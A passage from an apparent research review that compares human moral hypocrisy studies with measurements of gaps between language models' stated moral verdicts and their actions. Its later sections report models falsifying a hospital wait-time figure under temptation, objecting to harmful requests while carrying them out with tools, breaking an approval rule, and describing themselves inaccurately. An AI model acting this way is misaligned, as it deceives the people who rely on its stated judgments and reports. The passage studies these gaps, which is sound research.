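Sie's objection is less successful with the people who flipped the coin and ignored the result. Anyone who felt entitled to the good job could have taken it without flipping, as half of the participants in Study 2 did. Sie replies that calling a principle moral affects people so strongly that they deceive themselves to seem to follow it, even if they wouldn't accept it on reflection. That may be so, but these people still pretended to use a fair procedure, which is wrong whether or not they owed the stranger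 an equal chance. The objection therefore applies mainly to the 75% from Study 1 and much less to the cheating rates in the table.

The right human baseline depends on whether a language model fell short of an ideal or broke a duty. A model that recommends sharing a benefit equally and then keeps it may have described only an ideal. Dana's case is different because entering a false waiting time in a hospital record breaks a rule that almost everyone accepts. That case is closer to people misreporting a coin flip than to people openly taking the better job.

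### Judging oneself and judging others

Psychologists also use "hypocrisy" for a double standard, in which people judge someone else more harshly than themselves for the same act. *Modeling Morality in 3-D* distinguishes this from the kind Batson studied, in which people judge an act wrong and do it anyway. Each can occur without the other, since someone can condemn their own selfishness as severely as a stranger's and still be selfish, and someone who excuses only their own selfishness may act consistently with their judgment.

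Valdesolo and DeSteno did the best-known work on double standards, in papers from 2007 and 2008. They adapted Batson's task so that some participants assigned the jobs and rated the fairness of their own choice, while others rated someone else who had made the same choice. Participants rated a selfish choice as fairer when it was their own. In the 2007 study, the 76 participants also judged members of their own group more leniently, even though the groups were new and meaningless.

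Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel (2024), in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"*, repeated the 2007 study online with 610 people. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy*, participants first estimated how many dots were on a screen, and the researchers then randomly labelled them "overestimators" or "underestimators". Participants chatted online in groups of four about being in these categories. Then either they or another participant chose who would do an easy eight-minute picture puzzle and who would do 20 minutes of hard logic problems.

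The original result did not replicate. Participants generally rated task assignments as equally fair whether they had made them themselves or a member of their own group or the other group had. Only people who identified strongly with their new group favoured it. The analysis excluded "altruists" who had given themselves the hard task, so everyone who rated their own choice had picked the easy one. If anything, this should have made leniency towards oneself easier to find.

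This is less surprising given how small the original study was. Even if its 76 participants had been split between just two conditions, the difference would have had to be fairly large, with a *d* of about 0.65, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With a sample of 610 split in half, a *d* of about 0.23 is enough for the same chance.

In a second experiment, Robertson and colleagues tested 606 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans. These participants did rate the other side's choices as less fair than their own side's, although the task had nothing to do with politics. The bias didn't depend significantly on how strongly they identified with their party. When the researchers combined the two experiments, people rated members of their own group as fairer overall.

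FORRT's *Moral Hypocrisy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one attempt to repeat the 2007 study and marks it as failed. That verdict is fair for the study's main claim, that people excuse selfishness in members of an arbitrary group and condemn it in outsiders. The replication's first experiment also gives no support to the simpler claim that people rate their own selfishness as fairer than an outsider's. But the researchers asked people how fair a choice seemed, and the answers have no bearing on how many people act against their own standards by taking the good job while believing they shouldn't, or by misreporting a coin flip.

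*When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion* (2025), a newer study, does find that people go easier on themselves, but its results leave the explanation unsettled. It compares how acceptable 150 people found a transgression when it was their own and when it was someone else's. In the control group, people rated their own about half a point more acceptable. The gap shrank to 0.03 points among people who judged under a mental load, which suggests that excusing oneself takes some thought. But it doubled to about one point among people whose self-control the researchers had first tried to exhaust, although both procedures are supposed to make people rely more on intuition. The differences between the groups are also very large for this kind of research, with a *d* between 1.5 and 3.1, and need independent confirmation.

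### Power and hypocrisy

If power makes people more hypocritical, a baseline taken from students might be too low for officials and managers. The usual source for the claim about power is *Power Increases Hypocrisy* (Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky, 2010), which reports five experiments with Dutch students. The second author, Diederik Stapel, admitted in 2011 that he had fabricated data, and journals have since retracted dozens of his papers.

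This paper still appears in the journal's listings, but that doesn't mean it has been cleared. Tilburg University, where Stapel worked, marks another of his papers with Lammers as not fraudulent, *Power increases infidelity among men and women* (Lammers, Stoker and colleagues, 2011). That judgment doesn't cover the work on hypocrisy.

The paper has problems even if its data are genuine. In the first experiment, students recalled a time when they either had or lacked power. Half of them then judged whether it is acceptable to overstate travel expenses, and the other half rolled dice in private to determine how many lottery tickets they got. Students who had recalled having power were stricter about expenses (p = 0.08) and claimed more tickets (p = 0.04). No student did both tasks, and overstating expenses isn't the same act as misreporting a dice roll, so the experiment can't show that anyone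 broke their own standard.

The other four experiments measured only double standards. Students who felt powerful rated speeding, tax dodging or keeping a stolen bicycle as more acceptable for themselves than for others. In two of these experiments, students who felt powerless did the reverse, which the researchers named "hypercrisy". Students who recalled having power they felt they didn't deserve were also harder on themselves than on others. In the individual experiments, the tests showing hypocrisy among the powerful have p-values between 0.02 and 0.06, often with only about ten people per condition. Pooling the first three of these four experiments gives a much stronger result (p < 0.001), but uses the same data.

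Some of the published statistics are also inconsistent. In this design, the second number in an *F*-test should be the number of participants minus four. For the tax experiment, with 88 students, it should be 84, but the paper reports 68 for the main test. For the first bicycle experiment, with 42 students, it should be 38, but the paper reports 70. The follow-up tests use the right numbers, so these may be misprints, which are common and no sign of fraud. Still, the effect of power on hypocrisy needs a large independent replication before anyone adjusts a human baseline for it.

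## Forecasts of one's own conduct, questionnaires and field records

In the coin experiments, people acted within minutes of hearing which procedure was fair. Outside the laboratory, weeks may pass between what people say about their conduct and the conduct itself. To study this longer gap, some researchers ask people what they will do and later check whether they did it. The answers are self-forecasts, so a wrong one doesn't necessarily mean that the person broke a principle.

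### Forecasts that are too generous

*Feeling "holier than thou"* (Epley and Dunning, 2000) tested whether people overrate their own kindness or underrate other people's. In one study, Cornell students predicted whether they and their peers would buy a daffodil in an upcoming American Cancer Society drive. According to the journalist Benedict Carey, the researchers checked on the same students five weeks later. The table lists this result with others from Dunning's laboratory, most of which Dunning (2013) describes in *The paradox of knowing*.

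| Situation | Forecast for oneself | Forecast for others | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a charity daffodil | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Voting in a presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Cooperating with a partner in a money game | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Giving to charity from a $5 fee | $2.44 | $1.80 | $1.53 |
| Helping to pick up spilled puzzle pieces, alone | about 90% | 72% | 50% |
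| The same, in a group of three | about 90% | 50% | 23% |

The charity figures come from Cornell University News Service's *Americans aren't as nice as they think they are* (2001), which also gives the totals. Students donated $19.89 in total, or $1.53 each, which implies only 13 donors. Had they matched the forecasts, they would have given $31.72, or $2.44 each. The daffodil study had about 250 students, but they reported their own purchases, according to *science behind holier than thou* (2010), a news column. People are more likely to invent a charitable purchase than to hide one, so the true gap may be wider.

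Because the same students predicted whether they would buy and later reported whether they had, at least 40 in every 100 must have predicted a purchase and not made it, nearly half of the 83 who said they would buy. Some may have forgotten or never passed a stall, and the figures don't distinguish them from students who met a seller and chose not to buy.

People forecast others' behaviour better than their own, though still too favourably in every row. With the puzzle pieces, they overestimated other people's helpfulness by more than 20 points. They expected the presence of a group to reduce other people's helping by 22 points, close to the actual reduction of 27, but thought their own helping wouldn't change. People can also misjudge how a situation affects others, since 74% of the readers in the Cambridge shock study wrongly expected real stakes to reduce harm.

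Epley and Dunning attribute part of the difference to the use of base rates (how often people in general do something). Their participants used base rates to predict others' behavior but were unwilling to apply them to themselves. Dunning calls this "misguided exceptionalism," in which people know that circumstances constrain others but think of their own actions as the product of their intentions.

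In an experiment similar to Batson's, students could do a hard task themselves or assign it to someone else, who was either another student or a 10-year-old girl. Many predicted they would do the hard task themselves, especially to spare the girl. Most of those who actually had to choose took the easier one, and they were just as likely to do so when the hard task went to the girl.

People's forecasts of their own conduct can be too optimistic and still help predict who will act. In one of the voting studies, far more people said they would vote than did, but their forecasts correlated at 0.51 with whether they voted. A stranger's forecast, based on five facts about the person's view of the election, did almost as well, at 0.48.

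The size of the inflation also varies between populations. Dunning describes children at a summer school on Mallorca who predicted how many sweets they would give to other children, then had the chance to give them a week later. Children from more individualist countries, such as Britain, gave far fewer than they had predicted, while children from more collectivist countries, such as Spain, gave on average as many as they had predicted. *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?* (2008) reports the same contrast in sharing a reward, donating money and avoiding rudeness. A baseline taken from American students may therefore overstate the inflation elsewhere.

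### Expecting to object to racism

In *Mispredicting Affective and Behavioral Responses to Racism*, Kawakami, Dunn and colleagues (2009) studied a situation in which doing the right thing costs no money. Volunteers met two men, one Black and one white, and heard the white man make a racist remark about the Black man. They then picked one of the two as a partner for word puzzles. Other volunteers read about the scene or watched it on video and predicted whom they would pick.

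According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *why racial prejudice persists*, 75% of the readers and 83% of the viewers predicted that they would choose the Black man. Among people who were in the room, 71% chose the white man, who had made the remark. York University, where the study took place, puts that share at 63%, perhaps because the two accounts count different groups of participants. The people in the room also reported little distress about the remark.

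A rate of 63% is not far above the 50% expected if people picked a partner at random, so it is weaker evidence of a preference for the white man than it sounds. The forecast is the surprising result, because so many people thought the remark would decide the choice.

John Dovidio, one of the researchers, told Yale Daily News that people with unconscious biases don't find behavior that fits those biases as wrong as they expect to. In a commentary, Eliot Smith and Diane Mackie offered a more forgiving explanation, that people's emotions depend on the role they see themselves in. Forecasters may have answered as egalitarians, while people in the room may have had a different role in mind. A later review, *Confronting intergroup bias* by Kawakami, Karmali and Vaccarino (2019), finds that people often overestimate how much prejudice will affect them, including when they are its targets.

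Szekeres, Halperin and colleagues (2023), in *The aversive bystander effect whereby egalitarian bystanders overestimate the confrontation of prejudice*, measured whether people object to prejudice, a more direct way to express disapproval than choosing a puzzle partner. In four experiments with 1,116 people, participants watched an online game in which one player treated a minority player unfairly and sent the participant a prejudiced message. Some participants could reply, and the researchers coded whether they objected. Others said whether they would have objected.

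| Target of the remark | Said they would object | Objected |
|---|---|---|
| Black player, US | 58% | 29% |
| Muslim player, US | 50% | 45% |
| Roma player, Hungary | 70% | 20% |
| Latino player, US | 66% | 24% |

In the first two rows, the forecast is the average position of a slider from 0 to 100, which isn't quite the share of people who would object. The last two rows are better evidence because they compare yes-or-no answers with yes-or-no conduct. Szekeres and colleagues summarise the results as 61% against 24%, but they evidently include the Muslim experiment in the first average and leave it out of the second. With all four experiments in both averages, the figures are 61% and 29%.

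The Muslim experiment is also the only one with no clear gap. Its participants knew they wouldn't deal with the prejudiced player again, while those in the other three expected to play with him afterwards and so might have had something to lose by objecting. But the message about Muslims was also more blatant than the one in the first experiment, so it's hard to attribute the difference to that risk alone.

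Some forecasters in the Hungarian and Latino experiments saw the same message as the people who could reply, and about 70% of them still said they would have objected. But in Cambridge, the gap nearly disappeared once people who only imagined the choice went through the same procedure as the real Deciders. One difference is that the question "would you have confronted him?" suggests confronting him, while participants who could reply had to think of it themselves, and most went on with the game.

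People who felt more strongly that they ought to be free of prejudice were more likely to say they would object, but not measurably more likely to do so. The separate experiments support this better than the pooled estimate of 0.99, which appears to treat test statistics as effect sizes. In the last experiment, strong egalitarians' shortfall in objecting was related to uncertainty about how to respond. Someone who stays silent because they can't think what to say has failed to act on a value, but for a different reason from someone who takes the good job after losing a coin flip.

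### Forecasting more cheating than takes place

In the studies so far, people predicted that they would behave better than they did. *Are We More Moral Than We Think?* (Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould, 2011) found that people behaved better than predicted. The researchers gave University of Toronto students 15 tedious sums and promised $5 for ten or more right answers. They told the students that a software glitch made the answer appear if they pressed the space bar, and the students believed that nobody could tell whether they had pressed it. Another group saw the same sums one by one and said for each whether they would look at the answer.

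Forecasters said they would cheat on an average of 4.82 of the 15 sums, while students who could really cheat did so on an average of 0.96. The difference of 3.86 sums is large (*d* = 0.98), but the comparison involved only about 39 people, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 1.4 to 6.3 sums. The forecasts varied widely (*SD* = 5.32), so a minority who expected to look up most of the answers probably account for much of the average.

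The direction of the gap seems reliable. A pilot study with 127 people, in which forecasters made a single prediction, found an effect of almost the same size (*d* = 0.96), and a follow-up, *Perceptions of Affect Shape the Gap Between Moral Behaviors and Moral Forecasts* by Teper, Tullett and colleagues, also found the gap. One footnote in the 2011 article describes a test result as significant, but the result as printed is not. This is probably a misprint, since the test makes the same comparison with two fewer people.

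Teper and colleagues' explanation is that a real chance to cheat stirs up emotions that an imagined one doesn't, and that here those emotions held people back. All participants wore sensors, which they thought were switched off. Compared with the forecasters, those who could cheat had stronger heart contractions, more frequent bursts of sweating on the palm and a larger rise in a breathing-related heart rhythm that some researchers link to social engagement. Participants who sweated more or had a larger rise in this rhythm also cheated less, or forecast less cheating.

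A third group did the sums with no way to cheat, which shows how much of this arousal came from the arithmetic alone. The two heart measures were higher among people who could cheat than in this group, but the difference in sweating wasn't significant. This is some evidence that the temptation itself was arousing, but it is less clear that the arousal was moral. A student wired to a machine and told about a convenient glitch may well fear getting caught, and the computer was in fact counting the key presses. Students doing the sums could also earn the $5 honestly, and forecasters may not have appreciated this without trying the sums themselves.

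The study of racism raises a further difficulty for the emotional explanation. Kawakami and colleagues say that people expected to be upset and weren't, while Teper and colleagues say that people felt more than they had expected. Both could be right, and Teper and colleagues acknowledge that emotion sometimes undermines good conduct. But a theory on which people misjudge their feelings in either direction predicts only that their forecasts will be wrong, not whether they will behave better or worse than they forecast.

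### Pooled studies of intentions and payments

Studies of moral forecasts are few and mostly small. Much more research compares intentions with behavior, and what people say they would pay with what they actually pay. Meta-analyses have combined the results of many of these studies. Most of this work concerns health or purchases, so it is only indirect evidence about morals.

Sheeran (2002), in *Intention–Behavior Relations*, combined ten earlier meta-analyses covering 422 studies and found an average correlation of 0.53 between what people intended and what they did. If half of a group intends to act and half of it does act, a correlation of 0.53 means that about 77% of those who intended to act did so, compared with 23% of the rest. In practice, failing to act on an intention is the more common error. In the studies that allowed a count, a median of 47% of people who intended to act failed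 to, while 7% of those who didn't intend to act did so. At least 48% of the would-be daffodil buyers fell short, which is close to that median.

A correlation between intentions and behavior doesn't show that one causes the other, since habit or opportunity could affect both. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) therefore pooled 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations (*d*) and behavior by 0.36. Changing people's intentions does change their behavior, but by roughly half as much.

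People fall short of their plans even when those plans have nothing to do with morality. *On the psychology of self-prediction* lists studies in which people overestimated their future savings, their exam results and how long their relationships would last, as well as their gifts to charity and blood donations. Moral hypocrisy, the wish to look moral while avoiding the sacrifice, does not explain why people overestimate their savings, so some of the gap between moral forecasts and behavior is probably ordinary optimism about one's own plans.

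Economists often use surveys to value things that aren't for sale, such as a cleaner river. They call the difference between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay hypothetical bias. In *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, List and Gallet (2001) found that, on average, people said they would pay about three times what they actually paid, and that they overstated less for private goods than for public ones.

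That average is misleading as a typical value. In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (2005), Murphy, Allen and colleagues collected 83 comparisons from 28 studies. The mean ratio of hypothetical to actual values was 2.6, but the median was 1.35, because a few very large ratios pulled up the mean. Penn and Hu's larger update, *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (2018), again found that hypothetical values exceed actual ones on average.

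The median is close to the ratios from several moral experiments. People gave 1.3 times as much when the money was imaginary, both in the $1 dictator game on Mechanical Turk and in the £5 game on Prolific. The volunteers who made both kinds of shock decision in the scanner gave up 1.3 times as much when the decisions were hypothetical. The ratio was higher, at 2.5, in the original Cambridge comparison, where the readers answered a blunt written question. Four ratios are too few to establish a pattern, and the £1 dictator game had a ratio of about one, but the results suggest that moral choices involving money may not be a special case.

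A ratio also depends on which outcome the researcher counts. The daffodil forecasts overstated the number of buyers by a factor of 1.9 and understated the number of non-buyers by a factor of 3.4. When a language model says it would almost never do something bad, the ratio of its actual rate to its forecast rate can be very large even if the two differ by only a few percentage points.

### Whether ethics professors behave better

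If moral judgments govern conduct, we might expect professional ethicists to behave better than their colleagues, or at least more consistently. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust have tested this in a series of studies, many using records or observations of real conduct.

*The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011) reviews earlier studies of ethicists' behavior. Most philosophers questioned at a philosophy conference rated the ethicists in their own departments as behaving no better than the specialists in metaphysics and epistemology. Ethicists were no more courteous than others during conference sessions, although environmental ethicists left less rubbish behind. Ethics books go missing from academic libraries more often than other philosophy books. According to voting records from five US states, ethicists voted about as often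 as other professors, while political scientists voted more often.

Such records show conduct without relying on anybody's memory, but they usually don't include the person's own judgment of the act. A library's records can show that a book is missing, but not who took it or whether that person condemns theft. For voting, *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* reports a separate survey in which over 80% of professors thought voting was a duty, or at least better than not voting. That is consistent with a large gap between professors' views and their conduct if many of them don't vote, but the survey average doesn't show which non-voters hold the view.

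Schwitzgebel and Rust's own survey asked 980 professors in the same five states about both their moral judgments and their conduct. Of these, 573 replied: 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. They first rated acts on a scale from "very morally bad" to "very morally good" and then reported their own behavior. The web version had no back button, so respondents could not soften a judgment after admitting to the conduct. For some behavior, including voting, the researchers could also check the answers against what respondents had done.

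Ethicists didn't behave significantly better on any issue, though they had stricter views on some. Sixty percent of ethicists, 45% of other philosophers and 19% of other professors considered it morally bad to regularly eat the meat of mammals, but the three groups didn't differ significantly in whether they had eaten meat at their previous evening meal. As a group, ethicists thus had a wider gap between judgment and action because their standards were higher, not because they ate more meat.

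According to Schwitzgebel and Rust, moral reflection might improve both judgment and conduct, change neither, lead people to excuse what they already do, or reveal moral truths without affecting behavior. The results for meat fit the last possibility best. Other issues fit it less well, because the link between views and behavior was stronger among ethicists than among other professors for voting, but weaker for charity.

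The most useful comparison for a human baseline is between what professors say about answering students' emails and how many they answer. *Ethicists' and Non-Ethicists' Responsiveness to Student Emails* (Rust and Schwitzgebel, 2013) reports that 83% of ethicists, 83% of other philosophers and 85% of professors outside philosophy called it morally bad not to answer students' emails consistently. Most also claimed to answer at least 95% of them. Rust and Schwitzgebel then sent these professors three messages that looked like queries from students. According to BioEdge, ethicists answered 62% of the messages and professors outside philosophy 58%. Professors who claimed to answer at least 98% of their students' emails answered 64.3% of the test messages.

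The professors' moral views were related to how often they said they replied, especially among ethicists, but not to how often they actually replied. Their self-reports were at best weakly related to their behavior. If the researchers had relied on self-reports, they would have concluded that professors, especially ethicists, act on their principles about replying.

Three emails are a noisy measure of how often one professor replies. Someone who answers 64% of all emails would answer all three about a quarter of the time by luck, and this noise weakens any correlation. But noise can't explain the low average, because a group that answered 98% of its emails should have answered close to 98% of these. Spam filters and wariness of unknown senders may account for some of the missing replies, but it is hard to believe that they account for a third of the messages.

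Bioethics Today's *Are ethicists more or less ethical* objects that the survey covers a narrow range of conduct, that being a professor of any kind may shape people's norms and behavior, and that the sample leaves out clinical bioethicists, who apply ethics in hospitals. These are good reasons not to conclude that studying ethics is useless. They matter less for the gap between what the professors said about emails and what they did, because that gap doesn't depend on the comparison group.

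Psychologists would say that the email question lacks construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what it claims to. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young apply the same test to questionnaires about the safety of language models. A questionnaire on extraversion is valid only if people who score high also behave in a more extraverted way, and they argue that a model's answers need a comparable link to the behavior of agents built on it. They add that the behavior must carry over from one real situation to another. The human studies suggest checking each kind of conduct separately, since people's forecasts predicted fairly well whether they would vote, but professors' accounts of their email habits barely predicted whether they would reply.

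## Gaps measured in language models

In the email study, Rust and Schwitzgebel had each professor's moral opinion, a description of their habits and a record of what they did. Studies of language models usually have only two of these three, and few measure how much a model's answers differ when there is no incentive to do wrong. Reblitz-Richardson's October 2026 study, the source of the scenario about Dana, is an exception.

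### The same scenario without the temptation

In Dana's scenario, the state pays the hospital a bonus if its average wait is below 30 minutes, and the director has said the bonus funds three jobs, including Dana's. Dana can report the true average of 38 minutes and note that some hours were filled in by hand, adjust those hours to bring the average down to 29, or ask for an extension. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct usually entered the false figure, which contradicted the verdict it gave as an observer.

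Each of the 248 scenarios has a twin without the temptation. In the twin of Dana's scenario, mundane details replace the bonus and the threat to the jobs, while the three options stay the same. OLMo-3 then no longer entered the false figure in most runs. Like the group of Toronto students who did their sums with no way to cheat, the twin provides the matched null, which is the gap that remains when only the temptation is removed.

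| Condition | Share of scenarios in which OLMo-3 acted against its own judgment (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Temptation removed | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.18) |
| Temptation present | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.28) |
| Operator orders the violation | 0.58 (0.50 to 0.65) |

The last row confirms that the test can detect a large gap. On the 100 scenarios with a usable result both with and without the temptation, the temptation added 0.10, with an interval of 0.00 to 0.19, so on this measure it may have added almost nothing.

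A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so researchers can read the probability of each option's letter instead of counting choices. This finer measure gives a clearer result. The table shows the average probability that OLMo-3 gave to the violating option.

| | Acting | Judging | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation present | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Temptation removed | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

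The excess due to the temptation is 0.18 − 0.12, or 0.054 before rounding (0.021 to 0.086). Unsteady verdicts don't seem to explain it. OLMo-3 changed its verdict in 30% of scenarios when Reblitz-Richardson merely reworded the question, but the excess rose to 0.079 in the scenarios where four wordings produced the same verdict.

The temptation also affected the verdicts. As an observer, OLMo-3 gave the violating option a probability of 0.16 without the temptation and 0.26 with it, so the temptation made the model more likely to approve of the violation as well as to choose it. Measuring only the gap between choices and verdicts misses the change in verdicts, as it did in Batson's mirror experiment, where some people's standards moved towards their conduct.

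### Why 0.19 is not a rate of wrongdoing

Reblitz-Richardson selected the scenarios partly based on how OLMo-3 responded to them. Of the 208 scenarios in the four main groups, the model gave no stable verdict in 74, rarely or never took the violating option in 38, and took it and approved of it in 22. Reblitz-Richardson dropped these and kept the other 74, where the model's choices were mixed or went clearly against its verdict. Variants of the scenarios that passed the same screen brought the total to 136.

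The figure of 0.19 for OLMo-3 leaves out the scenarios without wrongdoing, which is like leaving honest people out of a study of cheating. It therefore doesn't mean that OLMo-3 gives in to one temptation in five, and it isn't comparable to the share of people who cheat.

It also counts a scenario only if the model took the violating option in most of 32 runs, whereas a person in Batson's task acts once. Across individual runs, OLMo-3 took the violating option 38% of the time when its verdict had favored another option. The similarity to the 37% to 39% of losers who ignored the coin in the online versions of Batson's task means little, because those people had not been selected for a tendency to cheat.

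The model also reasoned before giving a verdict but had to act by replying with a single letter. This difference probably accounts for part of the gap in the twins. When Reblitz-Richardson required a single letter for the verdict as well, the excess on the same 136 scenarios fell to 0.030 (0.006 to 0.053) but remained above zero.

### Different training on the same weights

The study also measured the excess in five models on a wider set of 586 scenarios, selected without regard to any model's behavior. The models gave each verdict and each action as a single letter.

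| Model | Developer of the later training | Excess due to the temptation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | Ai2 | 0.018 (0.008 to 0.029) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Meta | 0.028 (0.020 to 0.036) |
| Tulu 3, built on Llama-3.1-8B | Ai2 | 0.001 (−0.007 to 0.010) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Alibaba | −0.008 (−0.023 to 0.009) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, without its usual reasoning | OpenAI | −0.001 (−0.011 to 0.008) |

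Without the selection, the temptation moves the two affected models by only two or three percentage points on average. That average can still include scenarios like Dana's, in which the effect is large.

The most informative comparison is between Meta's Llama-3.1 and Tulu 3. Both start from the same weights, the numbers a model learns in its first round of training. Meta and Ai2 then trained the model further with different examples and methods, and only Meta's version has the gap. The two versions differ by 0.027 (0.017 to 0.037). Inconsistency in the human writing used in the first round can't explain this difference, because both versions learned from the same text.

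It isn't known which part of the later training matters. Tulu 3 already shows no gap after the first stage, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, so the cause probably lies early in that training. Identifying it would require changing one part of the training at a time.

Reblitz-Richardson also asked the models either to consider what was at stake or to restate the situation at similar length before choosing. Considering the stakes lowered the probability of the violating option by 0.35 in Llama-3.1 and by 0.08 in OLMo-3, although OLMo-3 rarely finished its reasoning within the limit. The effect also appeared in the twins, so reasoning may do more to reduce wrongdoing in general than to counter the temptation.

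That is encouraging only if following the rule is right. In another 264 scenarios, obeying an approval procedure would let an absent third party suffer a loss. GPT-OSS-20B broke the rule to prevent the loss in 54% of them before reasoning and in 25% after. Reasoning doesn't always help, either. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) tested 4,941 scenarios and report that the gap between models' stated values and their actions persists under explicit reasoning. They compared values with freely written dialogue and had no equivalent of the restatement task, so the two findings don't directly conflict.

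### Counting every reversal

A much larger figure comes from *When Agents Act* (2025), by George Strakhov with the model Claude listed as co-author. According to Reblitz-Richardson, nine models faced the same dilemmas both as observers and as agents that could call tools, and their choices differed between the two roles in 47.6% of 351 pairs.

The study counted reversals in both directions and sampled each answer only once. If the two options were equally popular, a reversal rate near 48% would be close to chance. Rewording alone changed OLMo-3's verdicts in 30% of scenarios, and without a similar check on these nine models, we can't tell how many of their reversals came from having to act. More reversals made the agent less interventionist (48.5%) than bolder (36.5%), which looks more like caution than temptation. In the shock experiment in Ghent, about a third of people also reversed their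 first decision, mostly for a reason they could defend.

### What models report about themselves

Some studies ask models to describe their own conduct, much as Epley and Dunning asked students whether they would buy a daffodil. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) had 24 models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, rate their own altruism and then choose between helping themselves and helping others. They rated themselves 77.5% altruistic on average but made the altruistic choice 65.6% of the time. This gap of 11.9 points (7.1 to 16.7) is much smaller than the students' gap of 40 points.

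The two percentages measure different things, however. The Cornell students predicted one particular act, while the models rated 15 statements from 1 to 7, and Andric converted their average of 5.65 into 77.5%. By this method, a model with an average score of 6 would have a self-reported altruism of 83% without having predicted any choice.

The choices have problems too. The prompt had the model advise a friend, so a "selfish" answer took nothing from anyone else and gained the model nothing. Andric acknowledges that this framing measures recommendations to others. In one scenario, the choice was whether to swim out to a drowning stranger or wait for help, and advising a friend to wait may simply be prudent. In a pilot study that offered a balanced option, every model chose it every time, so the 65.6% figure depends on having removed that option.

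Researchers can also test how well models' self-descriptions predict which models behave in a certain way. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about habits that vary between chatbots, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers. Each model answered every question 30 times, and 151 people rated samples of the models' responses to ordinary requests.

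The models described themselves consistently, but the average correlation between their descriptions and the human ratings was only 0.09 (−0.07 to 0.18). For caution, which the raters judged most reliably, it was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average. Only wordiness showed a sizable correlation (0.40), and even that was uncertain with 25 models.

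In this respect, the models are more like the professors who described their email habits than the students who predicted whether they would vote. But Contreras measured conversational style, and a model that is wrong about how wordy it is might still describe its honesty correctly.

Self-reports can't be used to distinguish between models that all give the same answer. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, asked GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash how they would handle a conflict between company policy and pressure to break it. All three rated their commitment to the policy at or near the top of the scale, but their compliance under pressure differed in the scenarios that followed. Unlike Reblitz-Richardson, the researchers kept both answers in one conversation, so the models' earlier commitment was available to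 them, and they still didn't always follow it.

### Objecting and then complying

A model with access to tools can refuse a request in words while carrying it out. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models, including GPT-5.4 and several Llama models, a simulated company's tools and 108 clearly wrong requests, such as hiding all female applicants from a recruiter. Models took harmful actions in 13.64% of trials under neutral instructions and in 2.76% when told to consider ethics.

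Bonás and colleagues found that language models refused or objected on ethical grounds while still taking a harmful action in 8.57% of the 16,822 cases with a substantive tool call. That is roughly 0.7% of all trials, of which there were about 194,400. Another model identified these contradictions, and a human author who checked 83 cases agreed with it only two-thirds of the time. The study had no human participants, but the natural comparison would be an office worker who protests and then does as the boss says.

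*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* compares models with people, but only on their judgments. Models judged morally questionable acts much as people did, though a little more leniently. When GPT-5 acted as an agent, it consistently condemned such acts but often helped users who asked for help with them. This isn't quite hypocrisy in Batson's sense, because you can disapprove of what someone else does and still think the decision is theirs.

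### People and models on the same questions

No published study appears to have collected both a moral verdict and an action from people and models in the same scenarios, with real consequences for the people. The closest is *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), which tested 47 Americans and ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3. The people and models all completed a standard questionnaire about ten values, such as security and benevolence, then read dilemmas taken from Reddit posts and chose among four actions, each expressing a different value.

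The correlation between the values participants declared and the values they chose was 0.41 for people and 0.32 for models. Huang and colleagues conclude that both people and models show a gap between knowing and acting. These correlations are too imprecise to show that the gap is larger for models. If each correlation compares average profiles, as the article's description suggests, it is based on only ten points, one for each value. The 95% confidence interval for the human correlation would then run from about −0.3 to 0.8.

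All the choices were hypothetical, and someone who values security in general might reasonably choose something else in a particular dilemma. The study is more useful for showing that the models varied much less than people did. In the dilemmas, any two models' choices correlated at 0.99 or higher, while the correlations between any two people's choices ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Testing ten models may therefore reveal little more than testing one, at least with questions like these.

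When people saw a dilemma a second time with its options rearranged, they gave the same answer 69.4% of the time. OLMo-3 gave the same verdict in 70% of scenarios after rewording, so inconsistency of this size isn't unique to models, although the two tests differ.

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, compare models with people on Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning. They gave 13 models six dilemmas, including Heinz's, and placed 86% of the answers in the top two stages. By the rough norms they use, only about 20% of human adults are in those stages. Some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers associated with lower stages. But Kohlberg's stages classify arguments rather than choices, so this mismatch is weak evidence of inconsistency.

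### Condemning one's own reasoning

Cao and colleagues (2019) found a double standard in people that involves no temptation. In one experiment, people learned that a man and a woman had each performed surgery. Nearly all (93%) said the two were equally likely to be doctors. They gave low ratings to "Person X", who said the man was more likely to be a doctor.

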